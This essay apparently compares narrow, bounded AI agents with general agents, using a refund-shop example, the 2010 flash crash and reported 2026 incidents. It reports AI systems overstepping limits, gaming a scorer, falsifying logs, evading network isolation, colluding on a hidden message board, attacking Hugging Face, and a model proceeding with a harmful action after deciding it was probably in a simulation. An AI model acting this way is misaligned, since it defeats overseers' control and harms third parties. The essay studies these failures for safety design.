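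But using a capable model in this role brings back the open-ended agent, and a simple program can act only on the kinds of notice that someone programmed it to recognise. A person can keep track of the wider situation without either problem but can be slow to respond, as the owner was in taking five days to read the email.

Information can also get lost on its way through the system, as the username format did. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that checking every component cannot replace checking the whole, because parts that each work as designed can still cause accidents when they interact. The refund desk could pass every check on its sessions and still send 15 dangerous replies. Someone would have to compare what the desk did with what happened to the customers, for example by calling a few of them each week.

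A general model that understands social norms is the remaining option. It needs fewer instructions and might warn about damaged electrical goods without being asked, but it also brings back the risks of a model with broad abilities.

An agent can also know a norm and still not act on it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want a system both to predict what people would condemn and to count that against an action. Mythos 5 did the first early in its run, when it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that it was probably in a simulation and went ahead. A later review of another test, which AISI carried out, found similar behavior. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, the model kept trying even after being told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test,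 and it often acknowledged the possible harm when asked.

In Anthropic's simulations of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. That is a large improvement, but a company using the newer models would still want a check that can block harmful actions.

### Which tasks need little context?

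How much context an agent needs depends on how many outside facts could change the right action. That number varies widely, even within the refund desk.

| Task | Outside facts that could change the right answer |
|---|---|
| Find the order number in a message | Almost none |
| Say whether a photograph shows a crack | Very few |
| Decide whether to pay | Recalls, new kinds of fraud, changes in the law |
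| Write to the customer | All of these, and earlier conversations with the customer |
| Revise the refund rule | Competitors' policies, the shop's finances, its reputation and much else |

Decision theory offers a way to put a number on this. Let U(a, c) be the value of action a in context c. The average loss from having to act without knowing c is

E[maxₐ U(a, c)] − maxₐ E[U(a, c)]

The first term is the average result of choosing the best action for each context. The second is the result of the single action that does best on average. If the same action is best in every context, the difference is zero, and the agent loses nothing by lacking the information. For example, an agent giving a customer an order number doesn't need to know what has happened to the kettle, because the number is the same regardless.

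The loss can also be small when context matters, provided some cautious action works tolerably well in every case. Suppose 1 claim in 1,000 concerns a recalled product. The shop's usual reply is worth 1 for an ordinary claim and −500 for a recalled product, so it averages about 0.50. A reply that tells every customer to stop using the damaged item is worth 0.95 in both cases, because it mildly annoys some people whose kettles are safe. If the shop knew which products had been recalled, it could average almost exactly 1. That information is therefore worth about 0.50 to a shop that would otherwise send its usual reply, but only about 0.05 to one that would otherwise send the cautious reply.

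The cautious reply needs no recall list or larger model, and it would also cover dangers that no manufacturer has discovered yet. But it works only because unplugging a kettle is so easy. The hospitals had no precaution that easy, since keeping every pneumonia patient in intensive care would have been expensive and would have left no beds for others.

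## How can narrow agents cause harm without leaving their bounds?

The cautious reply works because the shop's owner wants customers to be safe and the danger is easy to avoid. In some fields, though, a correct answer is itself dangerous, and some owners set harmful tasks on purpose. Even when every task is harmless and every owner is honest, many agents can together do something nobody assigned to any of them. Giving each agent more context wouldn't solve these problems.

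### Dangerous fields and dangerous owners

*AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an essay in the online publication Transformer, argues that narrow expertise in a dangerous field is enough to cause a disaster. An expert who wants to create a biological weapon needs a model that is very good at biology, whether or not it can do anything else. The same is true of large cyberattacks. The essay is commentary and contains no new evidence, but its argument applies to narrow agents. Confining an agent to one field limits how many kinds of harm it can do, but not how severe the worst of them can be.

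According to Bengio and colleagues, an AI system threatens human control only if it has intelligence, goals and the means to act. But a malicious person can supply the goals and the means. A model that only answers questions about viruses might therefore help someone kill many people without ever escaping human control.

Developers often can't remove the harmful ability and keep the useful one, because they are the same ability. A model that predicts which substances are poisonous lets a drug company discard bad candidates early, and a poisoner could use the same predictions. The Bounded AI proposal at least forces developers to consider this problem, because its specification covers whether people can interrupt a system's effects in time. Nobody can recall a microbe after its release, so a system that designs microbes might fail to meet the specification however narrow it is. Restricting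 the laboratory equipment would help, as with the DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, but only where people use that synthesiser.

Transformer also counts harm from abilities that seem benign. One example is the extreme flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o model, which may have played a part in several suicides without anyone needing to misuse the model.

Drexler warns that AI services would make dangerous agents easier to build, and that they could empower bad actors and speed up harmful applications. He says the usual concerns about economic, political and military disruption also apply in full. Collections of services might also start to behave like agents without anyone designing them to, and he calls for research on how to avoid this. He thinks large language models made these risks more urgent, because a model that can imitate many kinds of people could readily act like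 the worst kind of agent or help a person who wants power. He also hopes that AI services will help people manage dangerous agents.

The bounded design offers little protection against the system's owner. Suppose the owner of the refund shop tries to cheat customers with a rule that declines valid claims from people who have never complained before. The sessions apply the rule, and the more reliable they are, the more of these valid claims they decline. The gate doesn't block these decisions, because a declined claim involves no payment. An employee who checks a sample confirms that the decisions follow from the rule.

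A general model might refuse a job that it recognises as harmful, but people can split that job among narrow agents so that each part looks harmless. Only someone who sees the whole job can object to it, and in this design that is usually the person who set it. The people who write bounded tasks therefore need to answer to some outside authority, as ordinary businesses do.

### A crash without a culprit

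On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within 36 minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. The staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the federal agencies that regulate futures and securities markets, investigated it. Their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), begins with a mutual fund company that wanted to protect itself against falling prices.

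At 2:32 p.m., the company started to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that gain or lose value with the S&P 500 share index. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the whole market's trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. This was close to a bounded task, because it had a definite end and the 9% target stopped the program from selling faster than the market was trading.

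But volume is a poor measure of how many people want to buy. Fast trading firms bought the contracts and resold them, often to each other, and each resale counted as volume. If the market trades 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program's target for the next minute is 900. If fast traders pass the same contracts around until volume reaches 80,000, the target rises to 7,200, though no new buyer has arrived. In the actual crash, volume per minute rose to nearly eight times its earlier level.

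The price of the contract fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. By then, buy orders had dropped to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. The exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and when trading resumed, the price stabilised and began to recover. But many individual shares and funds kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades across over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 prices.

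Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, conclude that the fast traders made the crash worse but didn't cause it. Those traders had followed the same strategies on the three previous days, when nothing unusual happened. Bart Chilton, a commissioner of the futures regulator, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". Investors were already nervous about economic news from Europe, and buyers were scarce before the large sale began.

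These programs couldn't plan and didn't need to communicate. Each responded to prices and volumes that the others were changing, which was enough for ordinary strategies to cause a crash. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 could do much more than these programs.

### The message board

That month, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit security flaws in software. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target program. The instructions allowed it to use only one specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail. The tasks were limited, with a definite result, an automatic test and a fixed budget, although some budgets lasted for days. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work in complete isolation.

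OpenAI later let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the records. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board within about five days. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share models and data. According to OpenAI, the agents gained access to parts of the company's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

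The board began in a shared store of software packages that OpenAI had let the agents use. The permission they needed to install a package also let them leave notes there. One agent had concluded that it couldn't solve its task by the permitted method. It noticed traces of other agents in the store and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. A gate that checked each action against the agent's permissions would have allowed those first notes.

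Many of the agents that went looking for help had tasks that nobody could solve without cheating. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be exploited through the specified flaw, though this was unintentional.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. They expected the scoring program to read the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained improperly, so hundreds of them looked for ways to fool that check. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' inference that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks. Either way, they were trying to pass a test. OpenAI's scorer didn't read the records, so much of this work was aimed at a check that didn't exist.

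The agents also organised themselves. One became a coordinator, though nobody had given it that role, and for a time it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that originated with it. The coordinator had taken over from the agent that started the board, which passed on its notes because the coordinator had more budget left. The project therefore continued beyond the limits on any one agent. Resetting an agent's memory to an earlier point didn't interrupt the project either, because the agent's messages stayed on the board.

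Some agents gave up their own chance of success for the group. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the others useful information. Each agent's individual incentives would not predict this. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their tasks, but joined because they expected the research to be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain situations, which might explain the inclination, but the investigators didn't examine this.

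### A general model in a small task

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. The incident is evidence against relying on small tasks alone to keep agents safe. The agents had limited goals and budgets, and OpenAI had tried to keep them apart, but they still created a joint project that lasted for days and had a coordinator. The project closely resembled an open-ended agent made of many bounded ones.

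The agents in the attack, however, had broad abilities. About 95% of them ran on an internal research model and most or all of the others on GPT-5.6 Sol, both of which are broadly capable. OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do, and the agents could write and run programs for days at a time. A refund session that can return only "pay", "decline" or "refer" could not have posted a note or attacked anyone. The incident is therefore evidence about small goals and intended isolation, but not about the full design with a narrow model, short sessions and a strict gate.

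It also gives some reason to worry about the gate. In Anthropic's tests, the internet had been left open by mistake. OpenAI had network controls, which blocked at least one agent that tried to reach the internet directly, but that agent then got around them through a previously unknown flaw in the package store. Even a strict gate is software that agents may be able to attack, and tens of thousands of agents working in parallel make many attempts.

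OpenAI says the guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. METR didn't assess that claim but thought the disabled filters would probably have blocked many of the actions. METR's own account is limited, partly because its investigators relied largely on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read over a thousand very long records. They caught several errors in that analysis, expected there to be more, and couldn't rule out that the model had lied to them. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the report notes it.

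### Can people make collusion difficult?

Several of the proposals rely on AI systems to check each other, which works only if the checkers don't collude with the systems they check. In a 2022 essay, *Applying superintelligence without collusion*, Drexler argues against the assumption that very capable systems would inevitably cooperate against people. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that have common aims and can communicate freely. People can instead use many systems with different training, knowledge and objectives, restrict communication between them, and reward those that expose faults in the others' work. A system that tries to collude then risks being reported by any of the others.

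A simple calculation shows why numbers could help. Suppose a harmful plan gets through only if every reviewer stays silent, and each of k reviewers reports it with probability r, independently of the others. The plan succeeds with probability

(1 − r)ᵏ

If each reviewer independently has a 20% chance of reporting the plan, it gets past one reviewer 80% of the time, ten reviewers 11% of the time, and twenty about 1% of the time. So the reviewers don't have to be very trustworthy individually. But if all twenty run on the same model and react the same way, the plan still gets through 80% of the time.

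The July incident doesn't refute Drexler's argument, because the agents involved met almost none of his conditions, but it shows how far an ordinary set-up can be from the one he describes. Nearly all the agents ran on one model, many had the same problem to solve, they could exchange messages freely, and OpenAI hadn't assigned any of them to watch the others. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part. At least one agent declined after judging the activity malicious, but declining doesn't alert anybody. Drexler's arrangement needs agents whose job is to report, and a channel that the others can't block.

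Companies may not be able to achieve that diversity. A handful of developers produce the leading models, often from similar data, and a company that finds one model better and cheaper than the rest has little reason to pay for five. Restricting communication is also difficult, because the designers have to find every channel before the agents do. For example, when OpenAI provided a package store, the agents used it as a message board.

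Bengio and colleagues warn that even narrow agents could collude, and they would rather not depend on agents distrusting each other. If their Scientist AI can be kept free of goals, it would have no reason to collude with the agents it guards against.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes three ways groups of AI systems can fail. Agents with the same aims may fail to coordinate, agents with different aims may end up in conflict, and agents may collude, cooperating when people don't want them to. Drexler's remedy addresses only collusion, and might make the other two failures more common. Agents rewarded for finding fault with each other could waste effort in disputes or withhold information that another agent needs. Hammond and colleagues also warn that a group may develop abilities or goals that none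 of its members has. Diversity would not have prevented the flash crash, because the programs involved already belonged to competing firms.

### Testing the parts and watching the whole

A company can test an agent thoroughly before deploying it and find nothing wrong. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of discovering an unintended way to contact others. In 1,000 separate test runs, there is a 90% chance that no agent discovers it. But if the company then runs 30,000 agents, there is a 95% chance that at least one does. On average, about three isolated agents would make the discovery, and each could use it only on its own, but if agents share what they find, all of them can use a single discovery. So even if the test measures the probability of discovery correctly, the damage depends on how many agents can learn from the one that succeeds.

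Two rules can also cause harm together when neither is risky alone. Suppose the refund shop's pricing program charges 5% more than its main rival for a kettle, because the shop has better reviews, and the rival's program charges 1% less than the shop. Either program sets a sensible price and stops when tested against a competitor whose price stays fixed. When the programs react to each other, every round multiplies the price by 1.05 × 0.99, or about 1.04. After 60 rounds, a kettle that started at $60 costs over $600. The price rises whenever the product of the two factors is greater than 1, and nobody can measure that product by testing only one program.

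*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati et al., 2026) calls this kind of problem a "decomposition mismatch". Software engineers traditionally test components, then a limited set of interactions between them, and treat the results as evidence about the whole system. With AI agents, failures often come from the way planning, memory, tools, people and other agents work together, so the evidence has to cover complete runs and the interactions within them. Component tests remain necessary, and the paper doesn't suggest dropping them, but a list of interactions to test contains only those that somebody expected. OpenAI, for example, had no reason to list conversations between agents it believed were isolated.

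Test results can also become outdated. Of the 262 papers in the review by Mirto and colleagues, 105 mainly concern how agents behave in evaluations, and only 14 mainly concern whether the results stay valid over time. The review doesn't judge the papers' quality, so these counts measure research attention rather than how much has been established. At OpenAI, the problem developed over two months. In May, an agent in a training run couldn't obtain a file and left a note in the package store asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI notes that the research agents later involved in the attack had trained while an earlier message board existed. OpenAI would therefore have learned little about those agents from a test in April.

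A check on the whole system would therefore have to collect evidence that is missing from the record of any one agent.

| What happens | In one agent's record | Across the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves a note in the package store | A use of permissions it already has | Dozens of supposedly isolated agents answering each other |
| An agent hands its notes to another | A task that ends within its budget | A project that continues for days |
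| A program sells futures contracts | Sales at the planned share of volume | Volume soaring while buyers disappear |
| A pricing program reacts to a rival | A price that follows the rule | A price that never settles |

Some of these checks can be very simple. The five-second pause in 2010 responded to the state of the market, without anyone having to decide which trader was at fault. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend using such pauses more, with an orderly procedure for reopening. The refund shop's limit of $5,000 a day likewise covers all the sessions together. For agents that are supposed to be isolated, a monitor could raise an alarm as soon as one reads something another wrote.

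Understanding what a large group of agents is doing takes much more work. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days to analyse the July records. The records also have to be kept where the agents can't alter them. About 7% of those METR examined contained actions or results that the agents had falsified, though all the cases it found were small, obvious experiments. A monitor that relied only on the agents' own logs could miss more careful falsification.

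Somebody then has to act on the warning. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several signals and failed to act on others. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to agents that were using the package store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the volume of agent activity brought the store down. OpenAI took it offline, repaired the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The managers responsible for security incidents still hadn't grasped that the agents were communicating with each other, and a new message board appeared on 8 July.

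OpenAI at least owned all of those agents and could have switched them off. The flash crash involved many firms, and the exchange could pause trading in only one contract while shares elsewhere kept falling. If thousands of shops ran refund and pricing agents that reacted to each other, no single owner would have the records to notice a problem or the authority to stop it.

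## Could narrow agents compete with general ones?

A business that accepts these limits still has to compete with rivals that don't. If a rival's open-ended agent settles claims faster, designs better policies and needs no employee, customers and investors may care little about the risks. Researchers had a similar argument more than a decade ago about a stricter design, in which the AI takes no actions.

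### Advice without action

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that design in 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), hoped to build a powerful agent with provably good values. Karnofsky thought switching on such an agent would be more than 90% likely to end in disaster, even if 100 of the best-qualified people in the world had checked its design.

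Karnofsky called his alternative tool AI, and his example was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by distance and traffic and shows the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. An agent would also calculate which action scores best given the data, but would then carry it out. A tool displays the action, its likely consequences and the alternatives. Neither the calculation nor the display includes an instruction to maximise anything in the world, so Karnofsky saw no reason for a tool to deceive its user, though it might misunderstand a question. In almost all existing software, programmers could separate the calculation from the action. He therefore expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default, and thought such a tool could help researchers design a safe agent if they still wanted one.

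Yudkowsky disputed both the prediction and the claim of safety. He replied that most software acts without giving advice first. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without the user's approval. Showing people a plan is also harder than it sounds. A chess program's reason for a move may be a search through billions of positions, and a medical system might recommend a DNA sequence whose effects nobody can check, so the user has to take the advice on trust.

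*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool looking for the best plan has to consider every resource its owner controls, including the tool itself. If the tool is very capable, the best plan may well be to let it act.

People may also let a tool act just to save themselves work. A systems administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post described writing programs that answer a question, then letting them act once the answers prove reliable, and finally leaving them to run in the background. The administrator had needed long experience and many errors to learn how to do this without making a mess. A clerk at the refund shop who has approved a thousand recommendations in a row would probably also want to let the tool act without approval.

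### Faster actions and better questions

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will push people toward AIs that act without waiting for a human. Under Amdahl's law, the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole can get. If a person accounts for a fraction h of the total time, even an infinitely fast machine can make the whole process at most 1/h times as fast. A trading firm where a person causes half the delay could at most double its speed, which is too little to compete with a fully automated rival.

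The person can also become a source of errors. In chess between teams that each paired a player with a program, grandmasters at first chose most moves and used the program to catch blunders. By Gwern's account, human mistakes increasingly decided games from about 2007, some as trivial as a mouse slip. The US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones. And customers want directions only so that they can reach their destination.

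A narrow agent can also take people where they want to go, as Waymo's cars do. Similarly, the AI refund desk pays most claims without asking an employee. Suppose the model needs one minute per claim, and the 4% of claims above $200 wait another four hours for an employee. Then 96% of customers get their answer in a minute. The average is 10.6 minutes, but 9.6 of those are spent waiting for the employee, so a faster model would hardly reduce it. A rival that removed the employee would be faster only on the large claims, where mistakes cost the most.

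A reader who works in high-frequency trading wrote that the industry uses some of the most autonomous AI in existence, but that firms tightly restrict what it can do.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose the shop wants to find out how long a crack must be before its employees grant a refund. The answer is between 0 and 100 millimetres, and the shop wants to know it to within 0.1 millimetres. A system that studies randomly chosen claims needs roughly 1,000 of them. A system that chooses its own questions can ask about a 50-millimetre crack, then one of 25 or 75, and so on, halving the range each time, so it needs only ten questions. In general, reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε random examples but only about log₂(1/ε) well-chosen ones.

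AlphaGo, a more impressive example, first learned to predict moves from human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that those games didn't contain. Gwern extends the idea to choices inside the system, such as which parts of an input to examine, how long to compute, and how to design the next network.

There is also a short proof that an agent can't be worse than a tool. An agent can choose to only answer, so it has all of a tool's options, and the best option in a larger set is at least as good as the best in a smaller one. Gwern notes that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof also holds only for the quantity that the agent maximises. If the owner wants something slightly different, extra options can make the owner worse off. In the MONA experiments, for example, ordinary RL produced higher measured rewards but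 worse code.

These arguments make a strong case against systems that only advise, but a much weaker one for open-ended agents, because a narrow agent can also act quickly and choose its own data within a bounded task. The search for the boundary and the game of Go are both bounded tasks, since the search ends after ten questions and the game ends when somebody wins.

### What would a single agent add?

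In 2023, Drexler reviewed his earlier report and repeated its claim that unified general agents offer no compelling value. He argued that a collection of services can perform the same functions and gives people more ways to keep it safe. He attributed the appeal of unified agents to inertia, anthropomorphism and bragging rights.

Drexler's 2019 report argued that general agents would be more complicated than they seemed, because their builders would have to pack many different functions into one system. Large language models turned out to combine many functions in this way. Drexler concedes that this significantly weakens his argument without defeating it. He now considers it likely that people will develop general agents, even though services make them less valuable.

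One commenter pointed to a customer Drexler had left out, someone who simply wants more money. This customer would greatly value an agent that earns money in any way it can with little or no supervision, especially in an economy that rewards people for capturing wealth as well as creating it. The objection seems right. The refund shop's owner has to write rules, define tasks and read monthly figures, and the buyer of a money-making agent is paying to avoid that work. If the agent earns its money by cheating strangers, they bear most of the harm, so the buyer has little reason to pay for a safer design.

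Other commenters discussed conflict, in which each side repeatedly observes, interprets, decides and acts, and the faster side has an advantage. A single agent with all the relevant information could complete this cycle sooner than an open agency, where critics review proposals and a human chooses among them. One participant therefore wanted trustworthy "guardian" agents that could keep up with hostile ones. Another replied that armies test weapons before accepting them, and that an agent that keeps modifying itself would fail those tests because the delivered system might not be the one the army tested, so an army would use one only if it were already losing.

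The reply was that self-modification isn't essential. A rival that automates slightly more of its forces could disrupt everyone else's decisions, so each side would want at least the option of automating everything. Someone else doubted that officers want the cleverest possible robot, since cheap drones are easier to produce in large numbers.

The value of speed depends on the type of conflict. A ten-minute human review makes no difference to a weapons programme that lasts years, but it is too slow to help against a cyberattack that is over in five minutes. A gate with fixed rules takes only a fraction of a second, so competition puts much less pressure on an army to remove the gate than to remove the human review.

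### Can narrow systems do hard science?

Barnett and Gillen, both then at MIRI, claim in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* (2024) that some of the most valuable work requires a system that plans towards distant outcomes. They have in mind projects on the scale of curing cancer or building the first atomic bomb.

Nobody can write down the steps of such a project in advance, so people have to specify the result they want. The system will meet obstacles that nobody predicted. Preparing a response to every possible obstacle would take far too much computation, so it is more efficient to build a system that keeps track of the goal and works out a response when an obstacle appears. The system must also learn new facts and invent new methods after its training, as scientists on the Manhattan Project invented Monte Carlo methods, which use random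 numbers to estimate quantities too hard to calculate exactly. Barnett and Gillen conclude that a system that can do all this will behave as if it chooses its actions for their eventual results.

They define a goal of this kind using mutual information (MI), which measures how much one fact reveals about another:

MI(early actions; success | later state) ≤ ε

An observer can judge whether the system succeeded almost entirely from the later state of the world, without knowing which actions led there. If the goal is a cured patient, any method that cures the patient counts as success. Any limits on method have to come from separate constraints, and Barnett and Gillen expect simple constraints to fail against a system that is good at overcoming obstacles. For instance, a rule against false statements still allows the system to mislead people with carefully chosen true ones. Barnett and Gillen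 don't think current training methods can instil either the goals or the constraints precisely enough, so they expect such systems to be dangerous by default.

Barnett and Gillen set a high standard for useful work. They describe AI that makes research about 30 times as fast, which by Amdahl's law means people do only about 3% of the work. If narrow systems did 90% of the work and people did the rest at their old speed, research could still go up to ten times as fast. Barnett and Gillen grant that AI can be safe and economically useful for simpler tasks, such as writing fairly basic code. But they think such systems lack the skills that would greatly speed up research, such as designing novel experiments and developing new theories.

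The usual counterexample is AlphaFold. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures, a problem that had occupied biologists for half a century. AlphaFold's success shows that a narrow system can remove a serious bottleneck in science without planning anything. But people had already chosen the problem, measured many thousands of structures for it to learn from, and found a way to test its answers. AlphaFold doesn't decide which protein a drug should target or what to do when a trial fails, so its success doesn't show that narrow systems could run a whole research programme.

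The Manhattan Project suggests a compromise. Its leaders divided the work so strictly that most employees didn't know they were helping to build a bomb. A few people knew the whole plan and revised it when something failed. A research programme could similarly give its narrow tasks to AI and leave the overall plan to people, if it can accept the speed at which people plan.

An outcome-directed goal also doesn't have to be open-ended. A cure for one type of cancer is a definite end point, and the people who want it can set a budget and limit the methods used. Barnett and Gillen don't rule out such constraints, but they doubt that a trained system would reliably have them. A gate would impose them from outside the system, but a system trained to get past every kind of obstacle may treat the gate as another one.

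### What companies have chosen

So far, the largest AI companies have put much of their effort into agents. In early 2025, Observer reported that Google and Microsoft had gone "all-in" on them. OpenAI had just introduced Operator, which could browse the web and book travel, and Deep Research, which carried out long online investigations. By July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents with budgets that lasted for days. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies build agents because users want them, which makes them good business.

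Agents also become more attractive as they complete longer tasks. METR's lower estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, about 11 hours, is unreliable but can show what further growth would mean. If an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake at every moment, its chance of completing a task of length t is

2^(−t/h)

where h is the length of task that it completes half the time.

| Length of task | h = 11 hours | h = 22 hours | h = 44 hours |
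|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| 1 hour | 94% | 97% | 98% |
| 8 hours | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| 40 hours | 8% | 28% | 53% |

Each doubling of h makes the biggest difference to the longest tasks. A company that divides week-long jobs because a single agent nearly always fails at them would have much less reason to do so after two doublings. This is consistent with the estimate by Kim and colleagues that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. But almost half of the week-long jobs would still fail, and someone would have to identify them. Checking a week of work is much harder than checking ten minutes of it. The growth in task length therefore weakens the argument that dividing work gets better results, but not the argument that it makes the work easier to control.

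### Cheaper models for routine work

Even companies that don't worry about control may prefer narrow systems because they cost less. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from the chip company NVIDIA, argues this. It defines a small model as one that can run on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user. In 2025, that meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

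The paper argues that most calls an agent makes to its model are repetitive and narrow, so developers pay for a generalist and then use long prompts to restrict it to a few of its skills. A small model trained for those skills could do the job. Running a model with 7 billion parameters takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computation than running one with 70 to 175 billion. Developers can retrain the small model overnight with a few hours of processor time. They can also train it to use one output format, so it is less likely to produce an answer that the surrounding software can't read.

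The paper's evidence is weaker than its title suggests. It consists largely of benchmark results for individual models, including two families from NVIDIA itself, and some results compare a new small model with a large one from years earlier. NVIDIA also sells the chips that run such models. The paper acknowledges the opposing view that a large model of the same generation understands language better in general, which can help even with narrow tasks. Its cost figures also exclude losses from mistakes.

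In the refund shop, a small model's mistakes could easily cost more than it saves. Suppose a session costs two cents with a large model and a twentieth of that with a small one. For 1,200 sessions a day, the small model would cost $1.20 instead of $24, saving $22.80. But if an employee costs $24 an hour and spends five minutes on each referred claim, every unnecessary referral costs $2. Twelve extra referrals a day, or 4% of claims, would cost $24, which is more than the saving. For a company with millions of simple calls and few referrals, the small model would clearly be cheaper.

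*Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends using small models by default and large ones only for the hardest cases, including safety-critical judgements. This makes sense for quality and cost, but it gives the most general model the decisions where a failure would do the most harm. The system must also detect the hard cases, and any unfamiliar claims it misses will stay with the small model.

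The NVIDIA paper also describes how companies could move from general models to narrow ones. The agent's software records each call to the general model, and developers use the records to train small replacements. General models would handle new kinds of work until there were enough records to train a specialist. If the market develops this way, narrow systems will compete well for routine work such as refund claims, but badly for work that changes every week. Open-ended agents might still remain, since one of the paper's suggested arrangements puts a large model in charge of small ones.

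### Changing the incentives by law

Some researchers don't want to leave the choice to the market. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) distinguish five levels of autonomy by how much of a program the model controls. The refund shop could use a system at any of these levels.

| What the model controls | Example in the refund shop |
|---|---|
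| Nothing about what the program does next | It summarises a complaint for an employee |
| Which of several fixed paths the program takes | It chooses "pay", "decline" or "refer" |
| Which tool to use, and with what details | It proposes a $60 refund on a particular order |
| What to do next and when to stop | It investigates a claim until it is satisfied |
| New code, which it writes and runs | It builds its own payment program |

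Mitchell and colleagues, who work at Hugging Face, argue that risks to people grow as users give up control. A factual error at the first level of autonomy produces a bad summary, while at the fourth it can affect every later step. Outsiders may also hijack an agent and use it to steal confidential information. The benefits grow too, since a more autonomous assistant needs less guidance. They oppose only the last level, systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints", because that freedom could let the systems override human control.

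A programming agent that writes and runs code may be acceptable if it works in an isolated environment with fixed permissions. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 had also started out behind constraints, so a rule that permits constrained agents would have to cover how well the constraints hold, as well as whether they exist. A system's level of autonomy also doesn't measure how much damage it can do. The selling program in the 2010 flash crash followed a fixed formula and would rank very low on a scale of autonomy.

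Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, physicists at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, want broader limits. Tegmark uses "tool AI" for any AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals, which can include narrow agents. He wants companies to have to meet government safety standards before they sell a system, as drug makers must. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre focuses on systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would allow AI that is strong in one or two of these, but impose strict legal liability on developers of systems that have all three. He would also cap the computation used to train or run a model, suggesting a limit of 10²⁷ operations for training.

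People who want the United States and its allies to reach general AI first object that such limits would help their rivals. Tegmark answers that nobody wins a race to build something that nobody can control. Enforcement is a more practical problem. A commenter on Karnofsky's post imagined that any student could someday buy enough computing power to build a dangerous agent, and asked whether anyone would be comfortable relying on a gentleman's agreement. A cap on computation also becomes less effective as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, a system that needs 32 times the permitted amount today will fit under the cap in five years. The progress of small models, which the NVIDIA paper presents as good news for business, makes such a cap harder to maintain.

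The European Union regulates particular uses of AI instead of capping its autonomy or generality. Since 2018, its General Data Protection Regulation has restricted fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The later AI Act will require human oversight of systems in areas it classes as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring. It also places extra duties on developers of the most powerful general models but doesn't forbid building them. A wrongly refused refund for a $60 kettle would probably not count as a significant effect, so the refund desk could keep working without a clerk. A bank that used the same design to refuse loans would have to let customers reach a person.
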